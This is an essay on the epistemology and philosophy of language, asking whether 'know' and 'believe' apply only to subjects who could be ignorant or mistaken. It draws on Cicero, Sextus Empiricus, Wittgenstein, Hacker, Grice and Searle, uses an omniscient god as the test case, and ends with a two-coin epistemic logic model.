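# Whether knowing and believing require the possibility of ignorance

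## What does it mean to say that knowing requires the possibility of ignorance?

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, mostly asks what a person needs to know something. The usual answer is a true belief with grounds good enough to rule out luck. A less familiar view adds that it makes sense to credit someone with knowledge only if that person might not have known. This seems to have the odd consequence that a god who could not be ignorant of any truth would know nothing in the ordinary sense of "know". Some philosophers reason the same way about believing.

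Probably the earliest clear statement of the idea is in Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*. Brooks's *Cicero on the Gods* dates Cicero's philosophical works to the last two years before his death in 43 BC. In the third book Cotta, a Roman priest who speaks for the Academy (the school Plato founded, which was sceptical by then), answers Balbus, a Stoic who has defended a wise and provident god. Cotta goes through the virtues one at a time. He says that prudence is knowledge of what is good, what is evil and what is neither, but that a being to whom nothing evil can happen has no need to choose between good and evil. He argues that a god has no use for reason or intelligence either, because people use these to get from what is evident to what is obscure, and "nothing can be obscure to god". Nor does a god need courage, since no pain, toil or danger touches it. Cotta concludes that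 a god without reason or virtue is inconceivable.

Cotta denies here that god reasons, but leaves god's awareness of things complete. The passage is therefore only a precursor of the claim about knowing. To reach that claim, one would have to add that knowing, like reasoning, is a way of coping with obscurity.

### Superfluous or impossible

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic usually dated to the second century AD, gives a longer argument on the same theme. If god has every virtue, god has practical wisdom, and so knows what good, bad and indifferent things are like. Suffering is one of these things (the Stoics counted it as indifferent), so god must know what suffering is like. But nobody can know this without having suffered, just as a person blind from birth cannot form a notion of colour. God has therefore suffered. Whatever can suffer can change for the worse, and whatever can change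 for the worse can perish. But gods do not perish, so there is no god.

Sextus considers two ways god might know pain without having felt it. The first is to learn about it from those who have it. Sextus replies that even people with long experience of other pains cannot get a clear idea of gout from its sufferers, because some compare it to twisting, others to bending or stabbing. The second is to know pleasure and work out pain by contrast. Sextus replies that pleasure consists in the removal of pain, so nobody can have a notion of the one without having felt the other.

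Warren (2011), in *What God Didn't Know*, finds the second reply weak because if pleasure is simply freedom from pain, someone could enjoy it without ever having hurt. Warren calls the reply about gout powerful because it does not depend on any particular account of what pain is. But that reply relies only on the sufferers' disagreement. Sextus never objects that pain is too private for anyone to learn about from others, so consistent reports might have given god all the knowledge that wisdom needs.

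Warren's main contrast between the two texts is that in Cicero a god has no use for practical wisdom, whereas in Sextus a god cannot have it, because god cannot meet one of its conditions. As Warren points out, Cicero's argument is compatible with a god who has all the virtues and never uses them, unless one adds that nobody can possess a virtue without needing it.

Sextus argues that one particular piece of knowledge requires a weakness, the capacity to suffer. A god without that weakness would be ignorant of something, in the ordinary sense of "ignorant". Sextus is easily misread as saying that knowledge in general requires the possibility of ignorance. That is a stranger claim, which implies that the word "know" would not apply at all to a being that could not be ignorant of anything.

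Neither passage is good evidence that anyone believed its conclusion. Sedley, in *Carneades' theological arguments*, traces both to Carneades, the head of the Academy in the second century BC, who wrote nothing himself. Cicero's few lines correspond to a series of seven arguments in Sextus, each about a different virtue. Sedley thinks these were inspired by Aristotle, who had already argued that the gods lack moral virtue because exercising it would be beneath them. Cicero has Cotta explain that Carneades wanted only to embarrass the Stoics. Sedley thinks this explanation was a later attempt to excuse a shocking set of arguments, and that Carneades was building a case for atheism to balance the existing case for gods, so that his hearers would suspend judgement. Sextus had a similar purpose. Algra and Ierodiakonou (2015), in *Introduction*, explain that his kind of sceptic sets accounts of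 equal strength against each other until suspension of judgement follows.

The arguments can still be good, whatever their makers believed. Walton (1999), in *Can an Ancient Argument of Carneades on Cardinal Virtues and Divine Attributes*, repeats the historian Eduard Zeller's summary that every virtue presupposes an imperfection. Walton finds that this fits courage very well and temperance fairly well, while wisdom and justice give it only questionable support. Even for courage, the fit depends largely on the definition. If courage is overcoming fear, a fearless being cannot have it, but if it is doing the right thing where that is dangerous or difficult, a brave person need not feel fear.

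"Know" also has two possible definitions. If knowing is the result of finding out, then some earlier or possible ignorance is part of the idea, as fear is part of the first definition of courage. If knowing is a secure hold on the truth, however the subject came by it, then it is hard to see why it should involve ignorance. Much of the dispute is about which definition is closer to what people mean.

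### The terms

Anna wants to catch the last bus, which leaves at 10:40. A proposition, written *p*, is what a "that" clause expresses. Here, *p* is the proposition that the last bus leaves at 10:40.

Anna has *knowledge* of when the bus leaves if she has read the time off the current timetable, so that she is right, and not by accident. She has a *belief* if she thinks that the bus leaves at 10:40, whether or not it does. Most philosophers think that knowing includes believing, though William Alston denied this of God. *Ignorance* is not knowing something that is true. Anna is ignorant that the bus leaves at 10:40 if she has never thought about the buses, or if she has a firm but mistaken view about them. *Error* is believing something false, which is one way of being ignorant of the truth. Anna is in error if she has last year's timetable and thinks that the bus leaves at 11:10. *Doubt*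 is being unsettled about the matter. Anna is in doubt if she seems to remember 10:40 but cannot make up her mind because a neighbour has mentioned a winter timetable, and she can be in doubt without believing anything false.

A being is *omniscient* if it knows every truth, and *necessarily omniscient* if it could not have failed to. It is *infallible* if it cannot be wrong, either about one matter or about everything. A being can be infallible without being omniscient. If it formed a view only when it could not be mistaken, it would never be wrong but might be ignorant of nearly everything.

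### The argument in three steps

With *S* for any subject, the main argument runs:

1. "*S* knows that *p*" applies to *S* only if *S* could have failed to know that *p*.
2. A being of unbounded knowledge could not have failed to know that *p*.
3. So "knows that *p*" does not apply to that being.

Step 1 is the *ignorance condition*. The *error condition* is a parallel claim about belief, that a state is a belief only if its holder can have false beliefs. Anyone who accepts the error condition and thinks that knowing includes believing can also reach step 3, because on those assumptions a being that cannot have false beliefs has no beliefs and therefore no knowledge.

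In this argument, "failed to know that *p*" has to mean that *p* was true and *S* did not know it. Otherwise anyone could easily meet the condition. If the bus had left at 10:50, even a god would not have known that it left at 10:40, because that would have been false.

Step 2 also works only if the being is necessarily omniscient. Suppose that a being knows every truth but could have overlooked the bus timetable. It meets the condition for truths about the timetable, so "knows" applies to it there just as it applies to Anna. A being fails the condition for a truth only if it could not have missed that truth.

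A less obvious difficulty appears when one writes the steps in symbols. Let *K* stand for "*S* knows that *p*", □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". Then:

- Step 1 is *K* → ◇(*p* ∧ ¬*K*): if *S* knows that *p*, then it is possible that *p* is true and *S* does not know it.
- Step 2 is □(*p* → *K*): necessarily, if *p* is true, *S* knows it.

Step 2 rules out the possibility that step 1 requires, so ¬*K* follows, as the argument intends. But if *p* is true, step 2 also implies *K*, because whatever is necessarily so is so. The being then both knows that *p* and does not know it. Read at face value, the two premises therefore imply that no such being exists, rather than that it exists and lacks knowledge.

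Some defenders may welcome that. Those who want the being to exist, with only the word "knows" withheld from it, have to describe it without that word. Cotta does this by referring to what is obscure to god, not to what god knows. But if there is a last bus and the being does not know when it leaves, then by the plain definition the being is ignorant of that fact, which step 2 excludes. Defenders can avoid this by restricting ignorance to subjects that are capable of knowing. A stone does not know when the bus leaves, and few people would call it ignorant. If ignorance is restricted this way, the being neither knows nor is ignorant, and the argument succeeds, but the being then has the same standing as the stone.

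### Four choices

The three steps leave four things open, and an objection that sinks one version of the argument can leave another untouched.

Step 1 requires that the subject who knows something could have failed to know it. A weaker condition requires only that somebody could have. Under the weaker condition, a god can still know the time of the last bus, since Anna could easily be ignorant of it, and that is enough to give "knows" a use there. Reaching step 3 from this condition would take a truth that nobody could fail to know, and even then the conclusion would cover only that truth.

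The requirement can be that ignorance, error or doubt be possible. Requiring possible error is more demanding than requiring possible ignorance, because whoever can be in error can be ignorant, but not the reverse. The cautious subject that forms a view only when it cannot be mistaken can still be ignorant, because it misses so much, but it can never be in error. Requiring possible doubt rules out other subjects. A toddler at the bus stop can fail to notice that the bus has come, but is probably too young to wonder whether it has. If knowing required the capacity to doubt, the toddler could not know that the bus was there, which seems wrong. Ludwig Wittgenstein and his commentator Peter Hacker, who applied the idea to people's talk of their own pain, appeal to both doubt and ignorance, so it is useful to ask which of the two each of their arguments depends on.

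"Could have failed" may mean that the failure can be described without contradiction, or, more strictly, that the laws of nature and the subject's own make-up allow it. It may also mean that the failure was possible as far as the person attributing the knowledge can tell. Anna could have failed in all three senses. A god who is omniscient by nature could not have failed in the first sense, and so could not have failed in the second either. In the third sense, the answer can depend on the speaker. Someone who has never heard that this god is omniscient could say that it knows, but a theologian could not. There is also a physicalist reading, on which a subject must be limited because only finite physical things have mental states.

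The kind of possibility required also matters for machines. People say that AI systems know things, and current systems can answer questions in most fields that anyone has written about. If ignorance must be possible given the laws of nature and the subject's make-up, then engineers who made a system unable to miss the facts in some field would have stopped it from knowing them, which may be absurd. If ignorance only has to be possible in the sense of involving no contradiction, then no amount of engineering could bring a system any closer to losing its knowledge in this way, since one can always describe the system failing without contradiction.

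A statement that breaks the condition might be meaningless, false, or true but pointless. If it is meaningless, "god knows when the last bus leaves" makes no more sense than "the number seven is asleep" (assuming that makes none). If it is true but pointless, it is like announcing that Anna knows her own name. Because somebody bothered to say this, it suggests something further, perhaps that Anna has had a blow to the head. That suggestion, called a conversational implication, is false, but the remark is still true.

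Warren's contrast is useful here too. Cotta's complaint that god has no need of reason is closest to the charge of pointlessness, and Sextus's complaint that god cannot meet the conditions of wisdom is closest to the charge of falsity. Neither complaint shows that the words lack sense, although Cotta suggests this when he ends by exclaiming that such a god is inconceivable.

The choice also determines what step 3 means. If "knows" is false of the being, the contradiction derived in symbols returns, and the being does not exist. If "knows" is meaningless when applied to the being, the being may exist, but it is in the same position as the stone. If saying that the being knows is only pointless, the being does have knowledge, including knowledge of the bus timetable, and the philosopher and the believer disagree only about whether this is worth saying.

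## Why would "know" make sense only where the subject might not know?

The best-known modern argument of this kind is Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about pain. In section 246 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he discusses the common thought that only I can know whether I am really in pain, while other people can only guess. He considers this false in one way, because other people often know that someone is in pain, as Anna's friends do when they see the bus door close on her hand. He also considers it nonsense in another way, because nobody can say of Anna, except perhaps as a joke, that she knows she is in pain, and he asks what that could mean except perhaps that she is in pain.

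Wittgenstein is arguing against an old explanation of why people usually take Anna's word about her pain. As Hacker describes it in *Of Knowledge and of Knowing that Someone is in Pain*, the explanation is that Anna perceives her own mind directly, without evidence and (many thought) without any chance of error, so she knows that she is in pain and can report it. Wittgenstein starts instead from how children learn to talk about pain. A child who falls over cries, and adults teach the child to say "it hurts". The words develop from the cry, and a crying child is not reporting a discovery. People accept Anna's words much as they accept a cry, although she can use words to lie.

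Few philosophers have accepted the argument. Hacker, who defends it, admits this and quotes Crispin Wright's verdict that the idea of treating such utterances as expressions is "a dead duck". Hacker thinks critics have often stretched the argument to cover belief and intention, which Wittgenstein thought needed separate treatment.

### Where "I know" is in place

Wittgenstein returned to the word "know" in *On Certainty*, a set of notes he wrote in the last two years of his life and never revised. Many of them are about G. E. Moore, who in 1939 offered to prove that there is an external world by holding up his two hands and saying that here was one hand and here was another. Moore was sure that he knew this. Wittgenstein objects that people misuse "I know" when they just list what they know, since they normally say it when they are ready to give their grounds. He thinks it would make no sense,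 for example, for a visitor sitting at a sick man's bedside and looking into his face to announce "I know that a sick man is lying here". The sentence seems to make sense only because one can easily imagine another situation that would suit it, such as the visitor telephoning a doctor who suspects a hoax.

"I know that I have two hands" can be informative when there is room for doubt. For example, someone who wakes up in bandages after an accident may wonder whether she still has both hands. If Wittgenstein is right about pain, no situation could make "I know I am in pain" informative in this way, because nothing would count as someone being in pain without knowing it.

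He therefore objects in the case of pain that the subject could not possibly be ignorant, and in Moore's case that nobody present has any reason to think the subject might be. Only the first objection could show that "knows" never applies to a god, since the second could show at most that people seldom have reason to say that a god knows something.

Wittgenstein also asks, without answering, whether the lack of an occasion to say something makes it untrue. He remarks that nobody would ordinarily say of him that he knows he is sitting in a chair, or of passers-by in the street that they are conscious.

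### Hacker's eight conditions

Hacker begins with what people need the word "know" for. When Anna's neighbour says "I don't know", he admits that he has no information about the bus, whereas "I can't tell you" might mean that the time is a secret. Anna asks "Who knows when it leaves?" to find someone who can tell her. Her friends ask "Does she know that the 10:40 isn't running?" to find out whether they need to tell her. If she waits at the stop all night, "she didn't know" explains why. In each case, somebody is ignorant or might be.

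From uses like these, and from the links between "know" and words such as "doubt" and "certain", Hacker arrives at eight conditions for "A knows that *p*" to make sense. For Anna and the bus, they are:

1. "Anna knows that the bus leaves at 10:40" has to exclude a genuine possibility. It excludes three: that the bus leaves at 10:40 and Anna is ignorant of it, that the bus does not leave at 10:40, and that Anna does not know whether it does.
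2. It has to make sense to say that she believes, suspects or guesses that the bus leaves then.
3. It has to make sense to say that she doubts it, and that she is certain of it.
4. It has to make sense to say that she thinks she knows it but is mistaken, unless her knowledge is infallible, "if there is any such thing".
5. It has to make sense to say that she wonders whether the bus leaves then.
6. It has to make sense to say that she checks, and satisfies herself that it does.
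7. The ways of telling whether Anna knows it have to differ from the ways of telling when the bus leaves.
8. Her sincerity must not guarantee that what she says is true.

Hacker derives the conditions about guessing, doubting and wondering from the possibility of ignorance. If Anna might not have known the time, she might have only guessed it, had doubts about it, or wanted to find it out. If she can have doubts, she can also be certain, because she can put her doubts to rest. Hacker doesn't derive the condition about checking, but it probably also depends on the possibility of ignorance, since a subject that could not lack the information would have nothing to check. The condition about ways of telling is also closely related to the possibility of ignorance. If the same evidence always showed both when the bus leaves and that Anna knows it, nothing could ever show that she was ignorant of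 it.

The conditions about mistakes and sincerity depend on the possibility of error. The cautious subject, which forms a view only when it cannot be mistaken, can never wrongly think that it knows, and whatever it sincerely says is true. Hacker allows for such a subject by exempting infallible knowledge from the condition about mistakes. He does not exempt it from the condition about sincerity, although an infallible speaker fails that condition too. He offers no exemption for a subject that cannot be ignorant.

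Anna's own pain meets none of the eight conditions. If someone asks whether she is in pain, she cannot answer that she doesn't know, unless what she feels is a borderline case of pain. Nobody can inform her of it, and she cannot guess it, doubt it or check. Hacker rejects the suggestion that a delirious patient, tossing about in pain, does not know about the pain. He replies that this patient cannot answer any question, and that nothing in the patient's behaviour shows pain without also showing whatever "knowledge of the pain" might be. Similarly, a baby lacks words rather than knowledge. When a child learns to say "it hurts", nobody says that the child now knows when it is in pain.

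Hacker concludes that since ignorance makes no sense here, "know" has nothing to exclude. This is not quite right, because "I know I am in pain", if it means anything, excludes my not being in pain, which is possible. He must mean that "know" excludes nothing beyond what "I am in pain" already excludes. The word would then be redundant, but redundant words can still make sense. "It is true that the bus leaves at 10:40" gives no more information about the bus than "the bus leaves at 10:40", and it is not nonsense. Hacker himself allows that "I know I am in pain" may be just an emphatic way of saying that I am in pain. On that reading, if Anna says "I know I am in pain" when the door closes on her hand, she says something true.

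### Arithmetic and other exceptions

Hacker limits the conditions to contingent empirical propositions, which could have been either true or false. He does this partly to block an objection. People know that 2 + 2 = 4 even though nobody can seriously doubt it, so, the objection goes, the impossibility of doubting my pain shouldn't stop me from knowing about it.

Hacker answers that knowing a piece of arithmetic is different, because to know that 13 × 13 = 169 is to know a rule for redescribing quantities. Someone who has 13 bags of 13 marbles has 169 marbles, and if the count comes to 168, a marble has gone missing or somebody has miscounted. Hacker also denies that anyone can believe that 13 × 13 = 196. A pupil may write it down, but if he counts 13 rows of 13 marbles and doesn't conclude that 27 have vanished, Hacker doubts that he understands multiplication. This seems too strict, since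 the pupil has probably just swapped two digits, and most teachers would say that he believes something false.

People know that 2 + 2 = 4 though they cannot doubt it, so knowing does not always require possible doubt. But people can be ignorant of arithmetic, as Hacker accepts, and many could not say what 13 × 13 is. In section 246 Wittgenstein says that it makes no sense for me to doubt whether I am in pain, but that alone cannot show that it makes no sense to say that I know I am in pain. He also says that nobody can say I learn of my sensations, because I have them. This is closer to Hacker's point about ignorance, since people learn only what they did not know before.

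A more awkward case is "I exist". It is contingent, since I might never have been born, but nobody who considers the question can be ignorant of the answer. Descartes built a philosophy on the claim to know it, and his readers understood the claim. Hacker sets this proposition aside, along with "I am alive" and "the world has existed for many years", because philosophers disagree so much about how "know" works with them. That is fair if the aim is to compare my pain with other people's, but less satisfactory if the aim is to find a condition on all knowledge, because these propositions are where one would look for exceptions. However, "I exist" is not a clear exception. A newborn baby exists and probably does not know it, so perhaps anyone could have existed without knowing it.

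### From a special proposition to a special knower

Hacker's argument is about a special proposition, that I am now in pain, whereas the argument about an all-knowing god requires a result about a special knower. The eight conditions seem at first to provide that result. "God knows that the last bus leaves at 10:40" is about an ordinary contingent matter, but a necessarily omniscient god could not be ignorant of it, guess it or wonder about it.

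If Hacker is right, it makes no sense to say that Anna is in pain and does not know it, however she is described. But whether it makes sense to say that a god does not know something depends on how the god is described. "The all-knowing being does not know when the last bus leaves" is a contradiction, like "the bachelor is married", but "Whoever made the world does not know when the last bus leaves" makes sense. A believer thinks the second sentence is false but understands it, and would have to give up the belief in an omniscient creator if it turned out to be true.

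A theologian may reply that the creator is omniscient by nature and so could not be ignorant under any description. That would make the creator's ignorance impossible without making talk of it unintelligible. Hacker moves from saying that "A does not know that *p*" makes sense to saying that A's ignorance is possible, but a statement can make sense even when what it describes is impossible. For centuries people understood the idea of squaring the circle with ruler and compasses well enough to attempt it, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible. Hacker would probably object that mathematics works differently. But a claim about what a god must be like, as in mathematics, concerns what could not be otherwise, so it is not clear that his conditions cover it either.

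The condition about ways of telling gives a similarly mixed result. Suppose a voice from a cloud answers every question about buses correctly. Anna can read the timetable to find out when the bus leaves, but she has to ask the voice to find out whether it knows. The timetable settles both questions only after she becomes convinced that the voice could not be ignorant of anything. With her own pain, whether she has it and whether she knows she has it are never separate questions for her.

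The argument is also hard to state. If Hacker's condition is about sense, then "god knows when the last bus leaves" and "god does not know when the last bus leaves" are both nonsense. This avoids the contradiction that follows if the condition is about truth. But the argument also needs the premise that a god could not have failed to know, which itself applies "know" to the god. If the conclusion is correct, that premise is nonsense. A defender can still argue that the phrase "necessarily omniscient being" stops making sense when one tries to use it, but this criticism of the phrase does not establish that there could be a being with every power except knowledge.

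Hacker's reply to John Hyman could help defenders who worry that a god who neither knows nor is ignorant has the same standing as a stone. Hyman had pointed out that people can act for the reason that *p* only if they know that *p*. Anna takes a painkiller because she is in pain, so it seems she must know that she is in pain. Hacker answers that she only has to be not ignorant of her pain, and she isn't, because neither knowledge nor ignorance applies to it. A god without knowledge could then still act on the facts, which a stone can't do. But then little remains of the denial that this god knows, because a being that can answer any question about the buses, and act on the answer, has what people normally care about when they ask who knows.

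### What is odd to say can be true

Paul Grice thought that philosophers were too quick to draw conclusions about an expression's meaning from the fact that it would be odd to use it. In *Studies in the Way of Words*, he describes how a philosopher notices that people would not use an expression in certain situations, suggests that those situations all fail to meet some condition, and concludes that the condition is part of the expression's meaning. One of his examples is Norman Malcolm's complaint that Moore misused "know" when he said that he knew he had a hand. As Grice reports it, Malcolm's reason was that the word implies that an inquiry is under way.

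Grice accepts that nobody could explain what words mean without this pattern, but he uses the word "try" to show how it can go wrong. It sounds wrong to say that Anna tried to scratch her head if she simply scratched it, so one might conclude that people try only when something is difficult or when they fail. But suppose a doctor tells a patient with an injured leg to try to move his toes tomorrow. Neither has to think it will be hard. Somebody who knew nothing of the injury at the time can later say, correctly, that the patient tried. So the condition has to be weakened to something like the requirement that the speaker, or someone connected with the speaker, thinks or might think there was a difficulty. This looks more like a condition on having a reason to speak than part of what "try" means.

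*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains where such oddities come from. People in conversation normally cooperate, so they expect each other to say as much as is needed, to say what they believe and have evidence for, and to be relevant and clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the hearer looks for an assumption that would make it reasonable. Suppose someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The hearer may infer that the friend is the sort of person who might give in to the temptations of working at a bank, though the speaker hasn't said so. Grice calls what is implied in this way a conversational implicature, and it can be false even when the words are true.

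John Searle reached a similar view. Searle (1966), in *Assertions and aberrations*, took a slogan from J. L. Austin, "no modification without aberration", and replaced it with "no remark without remarkableness". Austin had held that people add a word such as "voluntarily" only when there was something unusual about the action. Searle thought that this was only one case of a general rule about assertions, which is that people do not bother to assert things unless somebody might have thought otherwise. Searle (1969), in *Speech acts*, calls it the assertion fallacy to mistake a condition for making an assertion for part of the meaning of a word in it. (William Alston gives a similar reply in the dispute over whether God has beliefs.)

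### Anna's name

Grice's example for "know" is a hotel guest who reports that the clerk wanted his name and that, luckily, he could give it because he knew it. The report is funny because nobody thought the guest might not know his own name.

Suppose a nurse tells Anna's brother, "She knows her own name", and he gathers from this that Anna has had a blow to the head. Grice offers a way to test whether the words mean this or only suggest it. If they only suggest it, the speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradiction. The nurse can add, "I don't mean that anyone was worried about it. We ask all our patients." The brother stops worrying, and what the nurse said about Anna is still true. But "She has stopped smoking, though I don't mean that she ever smoked" does not work, because she can't have stopped smoking unless she once smoked.

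Grice adds that a conversational implication of this kind usually remains when the wording changes, because it depends on what someone says and not on the particular words. "She is aware of what her name is" would worry the brother just as much, so the worry does not come from any special feature of "know".

This is a good answer to Malcolm but not to Hacker, who also holds that people know their own names. He writes that he doesn't guess or suspect his own name, though he might have to guess it if he had amnesia. His conditions require only that ignorance make sense, not that anyone suspect it at the time. "Anna has a name but doesn't know what it is" describes a patient with amnesia, but Hacker can find nothing that "Anna is in pain but doesn't know it" would describe. Searle conflated the two cases when he treated "I know I am in pain" as another remark too obvious to make.

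To test whether "know" implies that the subject might not have known, we can add a clause that denies this possibility: "God knows when the last bus leaves, and could not have failed to know." This sounds nothing like the contradictory "She stopped smoking, but she had never smoked." Believers have said such things about God for centuries, and their hearers have rarely complained of a contradiction. This is evidence that the possibility of ignorance is not part of what "know" means.

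The evidence is not conclusive. "I know I am in pain, and I don't mean that I might have missed it" also sounds acceptable, which Hacker explains by saying that people sometimes use "I know" just to agree or to complain, as when someone tells a fussing relative, "I know I'm in pain, you needn't keep reminding me." He also thinks that saying a dog knows where it buried a bone stretches the word, because dogs cannot answer questions. He could say that believers stretch it too when they talk about god. So passing the test shows only that a sentence has some acceptable sense, which may not be the ordinary one.

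### Sober or sobered up

White (1967), in *Mentioning the Unmentionable*, accuses Searle of confusing what is not worth saying with what makes no sense to say. Searle's example is "The President is sober today", which is odd if nobody had suspected the President of drinking, but still true. White contrasts it with "The President has sobered up today", which he says is neither true nor false if the President had not been drunk, even if a whole room of people wanted to know. Searle requires an actual reason to suppose that the remark might have been false, whereas White takes Austin and Wittgenstein to require that it be logically possible for the remark to have been false.

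We can use White's pair of examples to ask whether "knows" works like "is sober" or like "has sobered up". "Has found out" clearly resembles "has sobered up", because nobody can find out what they have always known. "Knows" seems closer to "is sober", which describes someone's state but not how they came to be in it. White likewise thinks that what Wittgenstein says is correct of discovery but not of knowledge, though he defends Wittgenstein's kind of argument against Searle in general.

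The objection from Grice and Searle therefore refutes the view that "know" requires a live question or an actual doubt, but not Hacker's argument about pain, which never depended on that view.

### Whether meaning can be separated from use

Hacker considers a milder objection, which he owes to Hyman, that the eight failures may only be oddities in how neighbouring words combine with "pain", and that people in pain still know they are in pain. People know the difference between right and wrong, for example, though nobody can forget it. Hacker replies that nobody can forget it because knowing right from wrong is partly caring about it, and ceasing to care is not forgetting. With pain, he says, none of the needs that "know" serves arises. Nobody has to ask Anna whether she knows that she is in pain, tell her so, or excuse her for not knowing.

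Hacker's position creates complications, which he accepts. If lying means saying what one believes to be false, he needs a separate account of lies about pain, on which Anna says that she is in pain when she isn't. If remembering means still knowing what one used to know, he needs a separate account of how she remembers yesterday's pain. If Anna knows that everyone in the waiting room is in pain, and she is in the waiting room, he has to break this down into her knowing that the others are in pain and being in pain herself. He compares this to the singularity at 0 in arithmetic. Such exceptions may be tolerable in one part of the language, but for an omniscient god they would cover every fact, and people would have to rework everything they ordinarily infer from "he knew", including that he could have warned them.

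Hacker says that his account of the uses of "know" owes much to Oswald Hanfling. In *A Situational Account of Knowledge*, Hanfling (1985) argues that people use the word for many purposes in many situations, and that no single formula is likely to capture them all. One case Hacker takes from him is that of a man who was told that *p* but did not believe it. Afterwards the man cannot say that he knew, but it would also be wrong for him to say that he didn't know, because this would imply that he had never considered the matter. Hacker comments that the man can "unmisleadingly" say only that he was told and didn't believe it. This strongly supports Grice, since a misleading statement can be true. Hanfling's main point also counts against the ignorance condition, because if no formula covers every use of "know", then "only where the subject might not have known" doesn't either.

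Stanley Cavell, an American reader of Wittgenstein and Austin, goes further. In *Must We Mean What We Say?* he considers someone who asks whether you dress the way you do voluntarily. You would take the question to suggest that your clothes are peculiar, and Cavell does not think this suggestion can be separated from the question's meaning. In *The Claim of Reason* (1979) he argues that the truth of a remark is not by itself a reason for making it. When a speaker has no point in saying something, it may be unclear what they have claimed, if anything. If so, Grice cannot first determine what someone has said and then ask separately why they said it.

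This view has some merit. Without an occasion, it is hard to tell whether "Anna knows her own name" means that she can say it when a nurse asks or, if she is four years old, that she can write it. But people also use the sentence without asserting it, as in "If Anna knows her own name, she can sign the form", which makes sense without suggesting that Anna has forgotten anything. Cavell could answer that whoever says the longer sentence has some point in saying it.

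That answer is reasonable, but it does not restore the ignorance condition. Even if every meaningful remark needs a point, the point need not be that the subject might have been ignorant. A preacher who tells the congregation that god knows what they did last night means that they cannot hide it, and they understand this. The preacher is not suggesting that god might have missed it.

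## Does "knows" become empty when the subject knows everything?

Another defence of the ignorance condition relies on the principle that a word means something only if there is something it does not apply to. If everything were vague, calling a thing vague would not distinguish it from anything else. Perhaps "knows" is just as empty when people apply it to a god that could not have failed to know any truth.

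Norman Malcolm argued in 1942 that some words work in pairs, such as "vague" and "clear", and that each needs its opposite. He thought that if philosophers persuaded everyone that all words are vague, people would stop calling any word clear. "Vague" would then contrast with nothing, so they would drop it as useless and have to invent a new pair of words for the old distinction. *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments* (Grant, 1956) quotes Malcolm's argument and attacks it. Gilbert Ryle argued similarly against the idea that our senses always deceive us. In a country with coins, people can suspect any particular coin of being counterfeit. But Ryle thought they could not suspect that all coins were counterfeit, because there would be no answer to the question "Counterfeits of what?"

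The principle has had several names, including "excluded opposites" and "non-vacuous contrasts". In *Universal and Exclusive Terms*, Baker (1969) thinks that its critics, notably Grant and John Passmore, are largely right, but wants to put their case more rigorously. Ernest Gellner, an anthropologist, called it the contrast theory of meaning and attacked it in *Words and Things* (1959), his polemic against the Oxford philosophers. In *The Strange Death of Ordinary Language Philosophy*, Uschanov (2001) calls Gellner's book very bad. Uschanov summarises the theory, as Gellner presented it, as the claim that a meaningful term must have both a possible example and a possible counterexample.

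### Ignorance in other subjects

If a phrase has meaning only when there is someone it doesn't apply to, "knows when the last bus leaves" meets that requirement, because it doesn't apply to a tourist who has just arrived. If the tourist's ignorance is enough to give the phrase a meaning, people can also use it of a god who knows everything.

Gellner makes the same point in one of his objections, using a joke that cherryorchard (2024) repeats in *The 'Contrast Theory of Meaning'*, a philosophy forum discussion. The philosopher George Santayana joked that some Spanish peasants are so poor that they eat nothing but lentils, and that since nothing in their diet contrasts with lentils, they eat nothing at all. The argument that a god who is never ignorant knows nothing has much the same form. The joke's reasoning fails because other people eat other things, which is enough for "they eat lentils"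 to mean something when we say it of the peasants.

Grant uses a more realistic example. Suppose art historians discovered that Vermeer had painted none of the pictures now attributed to him. There would be no genuine Vermeers, but the phrase "genuine Vermeer" would still make sense, and so would the announcement that all the Vermeers were false. People would still understand the difference between genuine and false because they also apply it to banknotes and antiques.

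Even Ryle's example supports less than it seems to, because the dependence runs only one way. A counterfeit coin is a copy of a genuine one, but a country where nobody had ever forged a coin would still have genuine coins. Knowledge and ignorance seem to be related in the same way. Ignorance is defined in terms of knowledge, but the usual definition of knowledge does not mention ignorance.

Suppose, though, that the two ideas do depend on each other. It still would not follow that anybody has to be ignorant. Singer, in *The Polarity Fallacy*, argues that people can understand freedom in a world without slavery, as long as they can imagine slavery. Singer's "polarity fallacy" is to infer, from the fact that two ideas depend on each other for their meaning, that neither can have instances unless both do. Another of Singer's examples is a world with light everywhere all the time. Its inhabitants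 might never notice the light, but it would be there. Similarly, a community of omniscient beings might have no use for the word "know", but they could still know things. (They would not even lack a contrast, provided that they had stones.)

Gellner also thought that the contrast theory led to a paradox. If every word needs a contrast, then so does the word "contrast", and language should sometimes work without contrasts. cherryorchard replies that "car" can have a meaning even if every car has the function of moving people from one place to another, because some things are not cars. Likewise, the theory requires only that some things are not words. This is a good reply, but it works only if the contrast can come from another kind of thing. Anyone who allows this for words should also allow it for gods, and then the tourist's ignorance is enough to give "knows" a contrast when the subject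 is a god who knows everything.

The argument about an all-knowing god therefore needs a more demanding principle, that the contrast must lie within the same subject. Wittgenstein's remark about pain has this form, at least as Passmore explains it in *A Hundred Years of Philosophy*. "I know I am in pain" would make sense only if I could contrast it with something like "I rather think I am in pain". Other people can use "I know he is in pain" because they can be uncertain about my pain, but their uncertainty does not give me a use for "I know I am in pain".

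One also has to decide whether the contrast must be actual. *Excluded-Opposite Arguments* (1981), a doctoral dissertation, distinguishes a strong form of the principle, which requires an actual case of the opposite, from a weak form, which requires only a conceivable one. Ryle's argument uses the strong form, since it requires a genuine coin to exist. Malcolm's uses the weak form, since he thinks the claim that no empirical statement is certain is trivial unless one could have been certain. According to the dissertation, Grant and Passmore confused the two forms and mostly criticised the strong one.

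### Two coins

A simple model helps show what the contrast has to be. Logicians have used models of this kind since Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In the model, an agent knows that *p* if *p* is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one.

Two coins lie on a table. The four possible situations are HH, HT, TH and TT, with the left coin listed first. Suppose both coins show heads and Anna can see only the left one. She cannot tell HH from HT. The left coin shows heads in both, so she knows that it shows heads. The right coin shows heads in HH but not in HT, so she does not know which side it shows.

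Her friend Ben can see both coins. He can tell all four situations apart, so what he knows depends only on the actual one, and he knows everything that is true in it.

To compare them, take the statement that at least one coin shows heads:

| Situation | Is it true? | Does Anna know it? | Does Ben know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | yes | yes | yes |
| HT | yes | yes | yes |
| TH | yes | no | yes |
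| TT | no | no | no |

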